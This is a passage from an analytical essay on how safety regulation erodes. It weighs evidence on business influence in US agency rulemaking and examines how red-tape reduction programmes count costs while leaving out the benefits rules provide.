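Downs, however, expected agencies and programmes created in the excited phase to persist, almost always, and often to have some effect, so he didn't predict that protection would return to where it started. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this by classifying 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which tended to come during or just after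 the peak of public concern. In the areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards.

That figure probably makes the later years look better than they were, because the "1930s" in the data last less than seven years and the "1970s" more than twelve. And new offices don't necessarily mean strict regulation, since an agency can keep its name and staff but stop enforcing the rules. Still, the finding counts against the idea that a government's response vanishes once the public loses interest.

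### Coffee's sine curve

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the legal scholar John Coffee (2012) combines the fading of public attention with Olson's theory of why small groups organise better than large ones. He calls the resulting pattern the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A financial crash angers the public, and political entrepreneurs use the anger to pass a reform that the industry would normally block. As the anger fades, the industry, which is better organised than the public, regains its advantage. Regulators apply the new law with increasing hesitation and enforce it weakly, and eventually the legislature cuts it back.

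Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, "a political orphan". He argues that even investors' organised representatives, such as pension funds and unions, may side with the banks on this issue, because stricter rules can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

The main case in Coffee (2018), *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Coffee reports that regulators drafted elaborate rules on bankers' bonuses but adopted none of them. The act also put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under close supervision, but Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The change drew new attention when several American banks failed in 2023.

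The timing of erosion varies too much to fit a regular curve. By Coffee's own account, the American securities laws of the 1930s stood largely untouched for about half a century, while Dodd-Frank did so for at most a few years. The British Parliament's ban on forming joint-stock companies without a royal charter, which followed the South Sea Bubble of 1720, lasted until the industrial revolution, and few people would now want it back. Europe acted more slowly than the United States after 2008 and arguably did less, but by 2018 it had not retreated in a similar way. Coffee suggests that American lobbyists need only win over one dominant party or the president, whereas no single party or leader has such power in the European Union. European banks are also compact groups facing a scattered public, so the comparison implies that political institutions can hold back erosion even where feedback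 is one-sided.

The downward half of the curve may also be partly a correction. Coffee concedes that hurried laws can overshoot. He thinks that $50 billion was probably too low a threshold, though $250 billion may be too high, and that a 2002 audit requirement was unduly costly for small companies until regulators and Congress relaxed it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (2013) instead attributes the cycle to Congress writing fixed rules for a changing economy, so even a good rule stops fitting and has to be revised. On that view, relaxing a rule is a clumsy way of updating it. Counting rollbacks can't settle which explanation is right, because both predict them.

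### Weakening without a vote

A rule can also lose its effect while its text stays the same. The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this "drift". *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) describes how most American social programmes survived decades of attack but covered a shrinking share of the risks people faced. Opponents could weaken a popular programme without the votes to repeal it, by waiting for conditions to change and blocking any update.

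The invented mixer rule could drift in the same way. Suppose the agency has four inspectors who can each check 5,000 machines a year, enough to cover all 20,000. If the number of machines doubles and the number of inspectors doesn't, each bakery gets a visit every other year, even though nobody at the agency has decided to enforce the rule less. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) lists this kind of shortfall as a known form of drift. It also explains why voters rarely object. To complain about drift, a person has to argue that an update that never happened would have made things better, and that benefit is as hard to see as a prevented injury.

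Drift doesn't always favour the industry. A rule that applies to firms with a turnover above £1 million will cover smaller and smaller firms if nobody adjusts that figure for inflation. Welfare and disability insurance, two of Galvin and Hacker's four main cases, expanded through drift. They also found that drift provokes resistance, because the people it hurts organise or form new groups. In health care and welfare, this resistance led to major new laws. So people may stay silent only until the gap between a rule and its purpose is large enough to notice, and they are more likely to notice an unpaid medical bill than a slightly higher risk of an explosion.

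The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen studied drift at the level of ships and factories. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes how people constantly make small adjustments to the way they work. Managers want lower costs and staff want less effort, and these pressures steadily push the adjustments in one direction. Over time, the way people work moves towards the limit of what is safe, and they may not know where that limit is until they have crossed it.

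Rasmussen noticed that backup protections make erosion harder to detect. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers against a leak, each of which fails one time in ten, and that ten dangerous situations arise a year. All three barriers will fail together about once in a century. If the night shift stops using one of them, a leak can be expected about once in ten years, but the other two still prevent one on almost every night, so nobody notices a difference. Meanwhile, another department may be cutting corners on the second barrier, unaware that the first is out of use.

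Rasmussen's best-known example is the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. He traced the disaster to decisions made in several places. Extra equipment and overloaded trucks had made the ship less stable, the company had moved it to a port where loading worked differently, and managers were pressing crews to save time. Each decision looked reasonable to whoever made it. From court reports on this and other disasters, including Bhopal and Chernobyl, he concluded that coincidence is a poor explanation for such accidents, and that they happen because cost pressure systematically moves organizations towards danger.

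This evidence is limited because courts investigate disasters. A shipping company that took the same shortcuts but was lucky left no court report, and neither did one that kept its standards for thirty years under the same pressure. So the cases show that drift can precede a disaster, but not how often cost pressure leads to drift or how often drift leads to disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the behaviour. The simulation is a useful check that the theory is internally consistent, but it builds in the pressures that Rasmussen assumed.

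Rasmussen's account matters to regulators because the erosion he describes happens inside firms. An agency could leave its rule unchanged and refuse every exemption request, and safety could still decline steadily. As he put it, "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel." He thought the most promising remedy was to make the limits of safe operation visible to the people working near them.

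### What a wary regulator would do

An agency can allow for bias in the complaints it receives. Suppose officials know that a trade association will attack 90 per cent of rules that cost more than they are worth, and 80 per cent of rules that don't. If the officials start from even odds, an attack should make them only 53 per cent confident that the rule is a bad one. Ninety letters of complaint should hardly change their view either, if a good rule would also have produced about ninety.

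One-sided feedback therefore can't erode a rule by itself. It might do so if, for example, officials naively treat their correspondence as a fair sample of opinion. Experienced staff who deal with lobbyists every week seem unlikely to make this mistake, though a new minister may be more likely to. Officials can also be naive in a subtler way, by discounting the firms' opinions but accepting their description of the problem.

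Political pressure can weaken a rule even when officials are well informed. The head of an agency may know exactly what a safeguard is worth and weaken it anyway, because firms have complained to the legislators who set the agency's budget. This kind of pressure mostly drives Coffee's sine curve. A way to tell whether officials lack information or are responding to pressure is to see what they do when good evidence of a rule's benefits appears. If they then keep the rule, they had lacked information, but if they still weaken it, a lack of evidence wasn't the reason.

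The lack of other data is probably the hardest problem for a wary regulator. Officials who know their information is biased still don't know by how much. The mixer agency can compare injury totals before and after its rule, so it doesn't need letters from the 24 bakers. A regulator of rare disasters has no such totals. It can discount the firms' claims, but it has no figure to use instead, unless it can learn something from more frequent events such as near misses.

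That missing number can matter in court. Coffee describes how the Business Roundtable, a lobby group for large American companies, sued to stop a 2010 rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors. In 2011 the judges struck down the rule because the regulator hadn't adequately analysed its costs and benefits. This wasn't a safety rule, and Coffee thinks it might have made banks more short-sighted. But a safety regulator could lose the same way if it had figures for a rule's costs and only arguments for its benefits.

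Officials can also discount complaints too heavily. If they learn to treat every complaint as lobbying, they will dismiss the letter about flour dust and taped-down switches along with the rest. The regulator would then misjudge a rule's drawbacks instead of its benefits, and could keep a bad rule for years.

### Rulebooks that keep growing

Rulebooks often grow from one disaster to the next. If erosion were the only process at work, they would shrink between disasters and return to their old size after each one. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, took up 66 pages, and the Dodd-Frank Act took up 848. Some critics of American financial regulation describe a ratchet, in which each crisis produces a hasty law and a political system with many checks and balances makes that law very hard to repeal, even when it turns out to be a mistake. Peters and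 Hogwood's finding that government activity stays high after its peak fits a ratchet better than it fits the ten-safeguard model.

The number of rules could be growing while protection erodes. Legislators add rules after accidents, in public and many at a time, while protection tends to erode through exemptions, fewer inspections and missed updates, none of which shorten the text. New rules can also cause some of the erosion. If 50 inspectors enforce 100 rules and the legislature adds another 100 without adding staff, each rule gets half as much attention on average. A firm can then correctly complain that it has never had so many rules to follow, even if inspectors aren't checking the rule that would prevent the next accident.

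The number of pages is therefore poor evidence on either side. If the ten-safeguard model is right, accidents become more likely the longer an industry goes without one. Researchers can check this where accidents are common enough to count. Commercial aviation seems to be a counterexample, since major American airlines went more than a decade and a very large number of flights without a fatal crash. Something kept their safeguards in place, or improved them faster than they weakened. Airline customers can also see failures on the news and choose not to fly, which gives airlines their own reasons to prevent accidents. The owner of a chemical store may not have those reasons.

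## Who actually speaks when agencies consult, and does it change the rules?

A US agency normally publishes a proposed rule and invites written comments from anyone. The final rule opens with a preamble explaining how the agency responded to the comments. Researchers can therefore compare the proposed and final texts, and count the commenters to see fairly clearly who takes part. It is much harder to show whose comments made a difference, since the agency may have changed the rule for other reasons.

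### Who takes part

For *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), the political scientist Marissa Golden read the comments on eleven proposed rules. Eight came from NHTSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Businesses, utilities and their associations wrote between two-thirds and all of the comments on each of these eight, and five of the eight received no comments from citizens' groups. Business was less dominant on the other three rules, which came from the housing department.

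Larger samples show a similar imbalance. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) covers almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 little-known rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses wrote about 57 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 6 per cent. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) covers 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution from industries such as boat building and coke making. Industry wrote 81 per cent of the comments and public interest groups 4 per cent. Industry commented on every rule, and public interest groups on fewer than half.

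The gap was even wider before the EPA published its proposals. In the roughly four years it spent preparing each rule, it logged an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as letters, calls and meetings, compared with nine with state regulators and 0.7 with public interest groups. The logs are incomplete because the law didn't require the EPA to keep them. The agency started more than a third of the written exchanges with industry, because it needed to know how the factories worked. One official, whom Wagner and colleagues quote from another scholar's interviews, said the alternative was to consult textbooks and write "rules that are ridiculous".

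The public was better represented than these figures suggest. Courts had ordered the EPA to issue 73 per cent of the rules after it missed legal deadlines, and Wagner and colleagues believe public interest groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those orders. The lawsuits affected when the rules came out but not what they required, and the hurry may have made the EPA more dependent on industry for information. State regulators commented about twice as often as public interest groups. In a sample of 35 rules, states that took a clear position mostly wanted more protection, though they disagreed with each other on many rules.

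Public interest groups seem to comment more on rules that get press coverage. Major newspapers covered only 12 of the 90 rules, and those 12 drew an average of 9.7 comments from public interest groups, compared with 1.4 for the rest. But about 60 per cent of the coverage appeared after the comment period had closed, so the groups' involvement may have prompted the coverage rather than the other way round.

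Wealth also affects who speaks within an industry. *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, a 2024 working paper by Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues, covers all 264,709 comments that seven financial regulators received on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act. The researchers matched 52,672 of these to 5,869 organisations whose wealth they could look up. About 12 per cent of commercial banks had commented at least once, against 2 per cent of credit unions, which are non-profit banks owned by their members. Credit unions that commented had average assets of $675 million, compared with $183 million for those that did not. Only 0.2 per cent of other non-profits commented, but most charities have no particular interest in banking rules.

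Most of the comments from individuals in that collection were form letters. An advocacy group or company writes the text, and thousands of supporters send it in. The political scientist Steven Balla and colleagues studied more than a thousand such campaigns that took place at the EPA between 2012 and 2016. People who each benefit a little from a rule can outnumber everyone else when somebody organises them, so the number of letters is a poor measure of who took part. Carpenter and colleagues left individuals out for this reason, and noted that the organisations behind such campaigns usually also send their own technical comments.

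### Whose comments alter the text

Golden also compared the proposals with the final rules and found no undue influence by business. Most of the changes were small. Companies often disagreed with one another, and when commenters were divided, the agencies tended to listen to those who supported the proposal. Eleven rules are too few to settle whether business has undue influence, but they show that the side that sends the most comments doesn't necessarily win.

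Yackee and Yackee reached a different conclusion. They compared whether commenters wanted more or less regulation with how the rule moved between proposal and final version. Only business comments helped predict the movement. Business influence also grew as the business share of the comments rose, as one would expect if a complaint asymmetry affects decisions. In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, Yackee (2006) found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention. Presidential attention made no such difference.

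For the air pollution rules, law students read the EPA's account of the main comments and classified each resulting change as weakening or strengthening the rule. The EPA discussed about 22 requests per rule and accepted 13, and 83 per cent of the changes weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

Those averages imply that about 16 of the 22 requests were for a weaker rule. If the EPA had accepted both kinds of request equally often, nearly three-quarters of the changes would still have weakened the rules. So most of the tilt toward weaker rules came from the mix of requests, and a smaller part from how the EPA treated them. That smaller part may not reflect favoritism, since an agency may have to consult again if it adds an unexpected requirement but can usually delete a requirement without doing so.

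There are other reasons to be cautious about the 83 per cent figure. The students often disagreed about how to classify a change. Agreement on the least reliable measure was only 0.36, and researchers would want at least 0.75. The students also couldn't separate large changes from small ones. Rules with more industry comments had more weakening changes, but so did rules with more comments from public interest groups. Perhaps complicated rules attract more comments and need more correction.

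Groups get another chance to object just before a rule is final, when the White House office that Sunstein once ran reviews it. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, examined 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Groups had lobbied on only 126 of them. Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the text of those rules before and after review, and found that about 11 per cent of it had typically changed. Each additional meeting that only industry attended was associated with a further 2.3 percentage points of change, while meetings with only public interest groups had no statistically significant effect.

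The estimate for public interest meetings was larger, at about 5 points, but its margin of error was more than 6 points either way. The study therefore doesn't show which kind of meeting had more effect, or that officials listened only to industry. Industry clearly had more meetings. According to Wagner and colleagues, an earlier study by Steven Croley (2003) found that 56 per cent of the office's meetings on rules were with industry alone and 10 per cent with public interest groups alone.

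The software also can't detect whether a rule became stricter or looser. In one of Haeder and Yackee's examples, the US drug regulator wanted to phase out inhalers that damage the ozone layer. Lobbyists asked for more time for one widely used asthma drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year. This was a concession to industry, but it may also have spared some patients a hurried change of medicine.

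Croley found that most lobbied rules changed during the review, but he didn't conclude that lobbying was the reason. Balla, Deets and Maltzman (2011) also found little sign that lobbying generally changed rules. Both studies could easily have missed an effect because they relied on the office's own yes-or-no record of changes, which counts even a moved comma as a change. In 2003, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, looked more closely at a few cases. According to Haeder and Yackee, it found that in 7 of 11 rules, at least some of the changes the reviewers recommended resembled what outside parties had asked for. GAO did not conclude that the outside parties had caused those changes.

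Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by looking for phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Wealthier banks and listed companies had more of their wording reused, but the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Technical and legal language seemed to explain much of the advantage for listed companies, while campaign donations did not. The measure includes the rule's preamble, where an agency may repeat an argument only to reject it. One of the five highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, an offshoot of the Occupy Wall Street protests. The group asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to close a loophole in a rule, and the agency did.

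Other research on the SEC gives mixed results. Steven Rashin (2020), one of Carpenter's co-authors, examined thousands of comments and found no link between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes. Ban and You (2019) found that the SEC was more likely to mention organisations that spent more on lobbying, but a regulator can mention a comment without following it. Organisations with less money may be able to partly make up for it by forming alliances. The political scientist Maraam Dwidar said in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, that agencies respond especially to coalitions of different kinds of organisation.

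Large numbers of comments seem to help less. In *Lost in the Flood?*, Balla and colleagues found that the EPA was less likely to make changes requested by mass campaigns than changes requested by other commenters. One plausible reason is that a form letter asking for clean air gives officials no new facts to check and no wording to add to the rule.

The best-known European study with a comparable aim, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall's *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (2015), found that business tends to lose. It compared what more than 1,000 organisations wanted from 70 proposed EU laws with what the laws finally contained, and businesses were less successful than citizens' groups. Many of the proposals would have tightened regulation, often with the support of the European Commission and Parliament, so companies were defending the status quo against both. Businesses did better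 where there was little conflict. However, these laws had to pass through public institutions, and an EPA rule on boat building gets far less attention.

Policy historians also often credit advocacy groups, rather than businesses, with significant changes in American policy, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014). But historians are more likely to write about major laws such as the Clean Air Act than about later amendments to a narrow rule, such as one on coke ovens.

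### Why influence is hard to infer

Agencies may anticipate objections. Suppose the agency in the chimney example wants filters that catch 90 per cent of the pollution. Expecting the firms to protest, it proposes 95 per cent and later settles for 90. A researcher comparing the proposal with the final rule would record a weakened rule, although the agency got what it wanted. If two years of private meetings had instead persuaded the agency to propose 80 per cent, and the final rule also required 80, the researcher would find no influence.

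Wagner and colleagues doubt that the first tactic can work well. Courts consider each objection separately and don't ask whether the whole rule is a fair compromise, so a deliberately inflated requirement could be hard to defend. The researchers also point out that environmental groups won five of the six cases in their sample that reached a judgment, which suggests that some rules were weaker than the law required. But Wagner found in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the 90 rules, and groups with few lawyers presumably choose their strongest cases.

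Firms may also choose where to comment. Groups lobbied the White House office on about one rule in twelve. If they chose rules that officials already wanted to change, changes would follow the lobbying even if it had no effect. Haeder and Yackee tried to correct for this by first modelling which rules attract lobbyists, but they could only account for factors they could measure. They describe their result as an association that may not be causal.

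Treating business as one group can hide which businesses won. The Dodd-Frank Act limited the fees that large banks could charge shops for debit card payments, but exempted banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks feared that the limit would become the market price for everyone, and asked the Federal Reserve to require separate rates for them, but it didn't. Carpenter and colleagues note that Federal Reserve officials had held individual meetings with several large banks but none with a small bank. A table comparing business and public interest comments would not show the small banks' defeat as a loss for business.

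A comment may also succeed because it is right, as the bakery's letter about flour dust was. *Do Comments Help Identify Regulations Inhibiting Productivity Growth?* (Xie, 2020) reports that comments from organisations, including advocacy groups, generally draw more on expertise and evidence than other comments do. So the advantage that Carpenter and colleagues found for technical language could mean that wealthy firms bought influence, or that they hired people who found real mistakes. To tell which, independent engineers could judge the merit of each comment without knowing who sent it or what the agency did. None of these studies included such a test.

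Libgober and Carpenter (2018), in *Lobbying with Lawyers*, used share prices to avoid having to interpret texts. They compared intraday movements in bank shares when the Federal Reserve announced rules, and found that the shares of banks that had commented did better than those of banks that had not. Investors have a financial reason to work out quickly who has gained from a rule. But banks may comment when they expect to gain anyway, and a rule that is better for a bank's shareholders isn't necessarily worse for the public.

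### After a rule is final

Nearly all of this research covers rules that are still being written. Before 1990 the EPA hardly regulated toxic air pollution from large factories, so even a weakened final rule usually left people better protected than before. There is much less evidence about erosion, which happens after a rule is final. The EPA later revised 70 per cent of the 90 rules, an average of about five times each. About 13 per cent of the revisions had titles such as "stay" or "exemption", which suggests relief for industry. Most revisions didn't go through public comment, and Wagner and colleagues usually couldn't tell who had prompted them.

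Agencies can also skip consultation when they make or withdraw a rule. In *Access Denied*, Minovi (2025) counted roughly 600 final rules that six US agencies issued in the first six months of President Trump's second term, 182 of them without the usual comment period. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), the campaign group that published the count, notes that agencies sometimes withdrew existing rules without comment. But US law permits exceptions, and they were common before 2025. The same congressional audit office reported in 2012 that, between 2003 and 2010, agencies had issued about 35 per cent of major rules and 44 per cent of other rules without first publishing a proposal. The European Ombudsman has also criticised shortcuts in EU consultations.

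### The first two claims

The claim that regulators hear more about burdens than about benefits is well supported for technical American rules that get little publicity. The evidence is slightly indirect, because most of the counts group comments by who sent them rather than by what they ask for, and a company that makes filters may ask for a stricter rule. But most requests in the EPA's own summaries were for weaker rules, as we would expect if the sender is a fair guide to the message. The claim is less convincing for famous disputes, where campaigns can bring in thousands of letters, and for rules on which state regulators speak up for the public.

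The evidence that this imbalance changes what regulators do is weaker. It probably does so for some little-known rules, and Yackee and Yackee's results support this directly. The air pollution rules suggest how it could happen without favouritism. If most requests are to loosen rules, an agency that grants a fair share of all requests will mostly loosen them. Golden's and Rashin's findings, and the European study, show that the effect is far from automatic. Researchers have not yet shown that one-sided comments gradually weaken rules already in force, because they have rarely followed a rule for long enough after it became final.

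## What do red-tape reduction programmes count, and what do they leave out?

Governments often review old rules to find costs to cut. Red-tape reduction programmes usually have a numerical target, and officials must decide what counts towards it. Most programmes count what the rules cost businesses. The harm that the rules prevent is reported in a separate document, if anyone estimates it at all.

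### Six hours at €50 an hour

The usual measuring tool is the Standard Cost Model, which Dutch officials developed in the early 2000s. By 2005 it was the most widely used way to measure administrative costs, according to the SCM Network's *International standard cost model manual* (2005). Administrative costs are roughly what businesses spend on paperwork for the government. The formula is:

cost per year = hours per report × hourly wage × number of firms × reports per firm per year

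Suppose 400 chemical firms must each file an incident report twice a year, and each report takes six hours of an employee's time at €50 an hour. The yearly cost is 6 × 50 × 400 × 2, or €240,000.

The formula doesn't include the harm that the reports prevent. If an engineer at the agency reads all 800 and, once every two years, spots a faulty valve that would have caused a €1 million explosion, the reports prevent €500,000 of harm a year and are worth keeping. If nobody reads them, the agency should abolish them. The model's estimate of the cost to firms, €240,000, is correct in both cases, but a minister can't tell from it which case she is dealing with.

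Officials could halve the cost with an online form that fills in what the agency already knows, so that each report takes three hours. Or they could ask for one report a year instead of two. Each change saves €120,000 and counts the same towards a target, but with yearly reports the engineer might learn about the valve six months later.

The model also excludes what firms spend on safety measures, such as a new valve or the interlock on a dough mixer. Officials with a target for cutting administrative costs therefore gain little by repealing the interlock rule, but they do gain by dropping the requirement to report injuries. This gives them more reason to cut the agency's sources of information than its requirements for safety equipment.

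There is still a good case for measuring paperwork. When a ministry creates a form, other people spend the hours filling it in. A small firm may have to answer to ten ministries, none of which sees the total time involved. The model's designers intended it to show those hours, not to settle whether a rule was worth having.

### From Reagan's order to ten-for-one

President Reagan's Executive Order 12291, of February 1981, required American agencies to estimate the benefits of major new rules as well as the costs and, where the law allowed, to adopt only rules whose benefits exceeded their costs. This kind of analysis could support a stricter rule. In 1982 the administration considered loosening the limits on lead in petrol. Three years later, EPA analysts compared the cost to refiners with the benefits, which included less lead poisoning among children, and the agency cut the permitted amount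 by about 90 per cent. President Clinton replaced the order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which kept the comparison of costs and benefits.

In 2003, the Dutch government promised to cut businesses' administrative costs by a quarter within four years. Britain and the European Union soon adopted similar targets.

An offsetting rule requires an agency to remove existing rules, or cut their cost, whenever it adds a new one. Under the "one-in, one-out" rule that Britain introduced in January 2011, a department that added a cost to business had to remove an equal cost elsewhere. The government raised the required saving to twice the new cost in 2013 and to three times in 2016. Canada followed in 2012 with a one-for-one rule that covers only paperwork, and made it law in 2015.

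In January 2017, President Trump's Executive Order 13771 required American agencies to remove two rules for each new one. President Biden revoked it in 2021. Trump's Executive Order 14192, issued in January 2025, raised the number to ten. It applies to guidance documents as well as rules, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Institutes “10-to-1” Deregulation Rule*. For the first year, the total cost of new rules minus the savings from repeals had to be "significantly less than zero".

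| Programme | Main requirement | Were safety rules exempt? | Did lost benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 12291 (1981) | A major rule's benefits must exceed its costs | No | Yes |
| Dutch target (2003) | Cut administrative costs by 25% | No | No |
| Britain's one-in, one-out (2011) and successors | Cut at least as much business cost as new rules add | Not in general | Not in the offset |
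| Canada's one-for-one rule (2012) | Offset new administrative costs | Not in general | Not in the offset |
| US Executive Order 13771 (2017) | Remove two rules for each new one, at no net cost | Not in general | Not in the offset |
| US Executive Order 14192 (2025) | Remove ten rules for each new one, at a net saving | Not in general | Not in the offset |
| EU targets (for 2029) | Cut recurring administrative costs by 25%, or 35% for smaller firms | No | Not in the target |

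Most of the offsetting rules had exceptions that could cover some safety measures. Britain exempted civil emergencies and, later, the building-safety measures that followed the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. Under Canada's law, the one-for-one rule must not compromise public health or safety. The American orders exempt areas such as national security, and the White House budget office can waive the requirement for other rules.

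An offset counts what a rule costs businesses but leaves out the protection it provides. Suppose the agency that regulates dough mixers wants a new rule on oven doors that would cost bakeries £3 million a year. It could offset that cost by repealing the interlock rule or by abolishing a paper logbook that nobody reads, each of which also costs bakeries £3 million a year. The account would balance either way, but repealing the interlock rule would lose bakers protection worth £4.8 million a year, while abolishing the logbook would leave no baker worse off.

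Without the offset, the agency might never have looked for the logbook, since the agency doesn't pay for it. This is the best argument for requiring offsets, and it is strongest when an agency has many useless requirements. Once those are gone, the agency has to either remove a rule that does some good or give up the new one, however useful it would be.

American agencies still have to analyse important rules one by one, so the £4.8 million should appear somewhere. *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, explains that an ordinary analysis is meant to assess a particular rule, while the ten-for-one account is meant to add up costs and savings across all qualifying rules. The account adjusts for timing, so a one-time saving of $200 million can't offset a rule that costs $200 million every year. At the 7 per cent rate OIRA uses, that saving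 is worth only $14 million a year. But the account leaves out the benefits of the rules.

### What did the programmes save?

Supporters of red-tape reduction cite British Columbia most often as a success. In 2001 a new provincial government promised to cut regulation by a third in three years. Officials counted every requirement that a person or firm had to meet and found more than 300,000. The government then exceeded its target. Laura Jones of the Canadian Federation of Independent Business, a lobby group for small firms, has described some of the old rules, including one with no obvious protective purpose that set how many par-four holes a golf course needed.

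Bentley Coffey and Patrick McLaughlin, in a 2021 paper for the Mercatus Center, estimated that the reform raised the province's economic growth by about one percentage point a year. That would be a large effect, but the same government also cut income taxes in 2001, which makes deregulation's effect harder to isolate. A count of requirements gives a requirement for a saw guard the same weight as one for a par-four golf hole. Neither the count nor the growth figure would show whether injuries had changed.

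The European Union's first programme, from 2007 to 2012, also produced useful simplification. One of its largest measures made electronic VAT invoices as acceptable as paper ones. The Commission estimated that firms could save up to €18 billion a year if they all switched. A tax office can check an electronic invoice at least as well as a paper one, so firms could save that money without anyone losing protection.

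Official savings don't always match what firms notice. Dutch businesses said they noticed little difference from their government's programme, and its next programme focused more on the rules that irritated them most. In Britain, the National Audit Office reported in 2016 that the government's target for business savings left out some of the largest new costs, including a higher minimum wage. A total that omits such costs can also understate the burden on firms.

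The American figures for 2025 are much larger. OIRA's *Final Accounting for Fiscal Year 2025 under EO 14192* lists 646 deregulatory actions against five significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to one, and puts the savings at $211.8 billion in present and future costs. Only 218 of the 646 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal government's permanent rules. The full list also includes changes to guidance and policies, according to OIRA's *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*.

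The American Action Forum, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, found the ratio hard to check because some items never appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Its own review, *2025* (2026), put net savings for the calendar year at $129.7 billion, most of it from only two actions. The think tank acknowledges in *The Daily Dish* that different dates and exemptions probably explain much of the gap between the two totals. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) examines whether the savings come from real deregulation or from housekeeping.

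If most of the 646 actions were housekeeping, they probably did little harm to safety, and firms gained less than the ratio suggests. The few large actions matter more, and total cost savings don't show whether they were good decisions. The 2026 plan has 702 deregulatory actions with projected savings of $1.5 trillion, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*.

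### Counting deaths that did not happen

The EPA has counted the benefits of its air rules for decades. Its analysts estimate how much pollution a rule removes and how much cleaner the air becomes where people live. They then use medical studies to estimate how many illnesses and deaths this will prevent, and assign a money value to each. They follow Schelling's approach to value the deaths avoided.

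EPA's *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act 1990-2020*, published in 2011, applied this method to the whole programme that Congress created in 1990. It projected that the programme would prevent more than 230,000 early deaths in 2020 and save 17 million working days. In the central estimate, the benefits were more than 30 times the costs, with a low estimate of about three times and a high estimate of 90 times.

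About 85 per cent of those benefits came from fewer deaths due to fine particles, so they depend heavily on the estimated link between particle exposure and death. Without them, the central estimate of benefits would still be about four and a half times the costs. The EPA was judging its own work, which is a reason for caution, although its *Benefits and Costs of the Clean Air Act* reports that outside experts had reviewed the agency's previous study. A ratio for a whole programme also doesn't show that each rule in it is worthwhile, because a few very good rules could offset several bad ones.

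### The turbine rule of January 2026

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, limits nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines, which burn gas to generate electricity or drive machinery. Nitrogen oxides help to form both ozone and fine particles. In the accompanying economic analysis, EPA (2026) announced that it was "no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing either ozone or fine particles. It will still estimate emissions in tons, but it will not put a monetary value on their effects until it is confident enough in its modelling.

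The EPA's analysis describes the asthma, heart disease and early death linked to the pollution, but it doesn't estimate how many cases the rule would prevent or cause. The EPA argues that its old estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It particularly distrusts figures that assign one national value to each ton of pollution, since a ton released near a city affects more people than a ton released far from one. It also says that the effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner, and it may in future treat harm below the national air quality standards separately.

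The EPA still states the costs in dollars. It estimates that tighter limits on some turbines will cost $19.4 million up to 2032, using a 3 per cent discount rate. A looser limit for large, efficient turbines that run less than half the time will save between $53.2 million and $106.4 million, mostly on fuel. The net saving is therefore between $33.8 million and $87 million. There is a reasonable case for the looser limit, because turbines of this kind did not exist when the EPA wrote the previous standard in 2006.

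The estimated fuel savings cover 30 years, the assumed life of a turbine, while the estimates of operating costs and emissions stop at 2032. This makes the rule look cheaper than it would if every estimate covered 30 years. But the EPA says it probably overstated the cost per turbine of tighter limits, because it assumed smaller turbines would use more expensive equipment than they are likely to need.

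The EPA's yearly emission figures add up to a net change of between 765 tons less pollution and 220 tons more, depending on how many of the efficient turbines companies build. These figures don't show whether people's health will improve or get worse by 2032. The amounts are small, though. Even if each ton did $20,000 of harm, an extra 220 tons would do $4.4 million of harm, far less than the estimated saving.

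The missing figure matters more for comparing the rule with stricter alternatives. Under President Biden, the EPA had proposed much wider use of catalytic equipment that removes nitrogen oxides from the exhaust. The final version will cut pollution by much less than that proposal would have, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *EPA Weakens New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion and Gas Turbines*. The analysis gives the cost of the extra equipment in dollars but only describes the extra health benefits in words, so it can't show which version is better.

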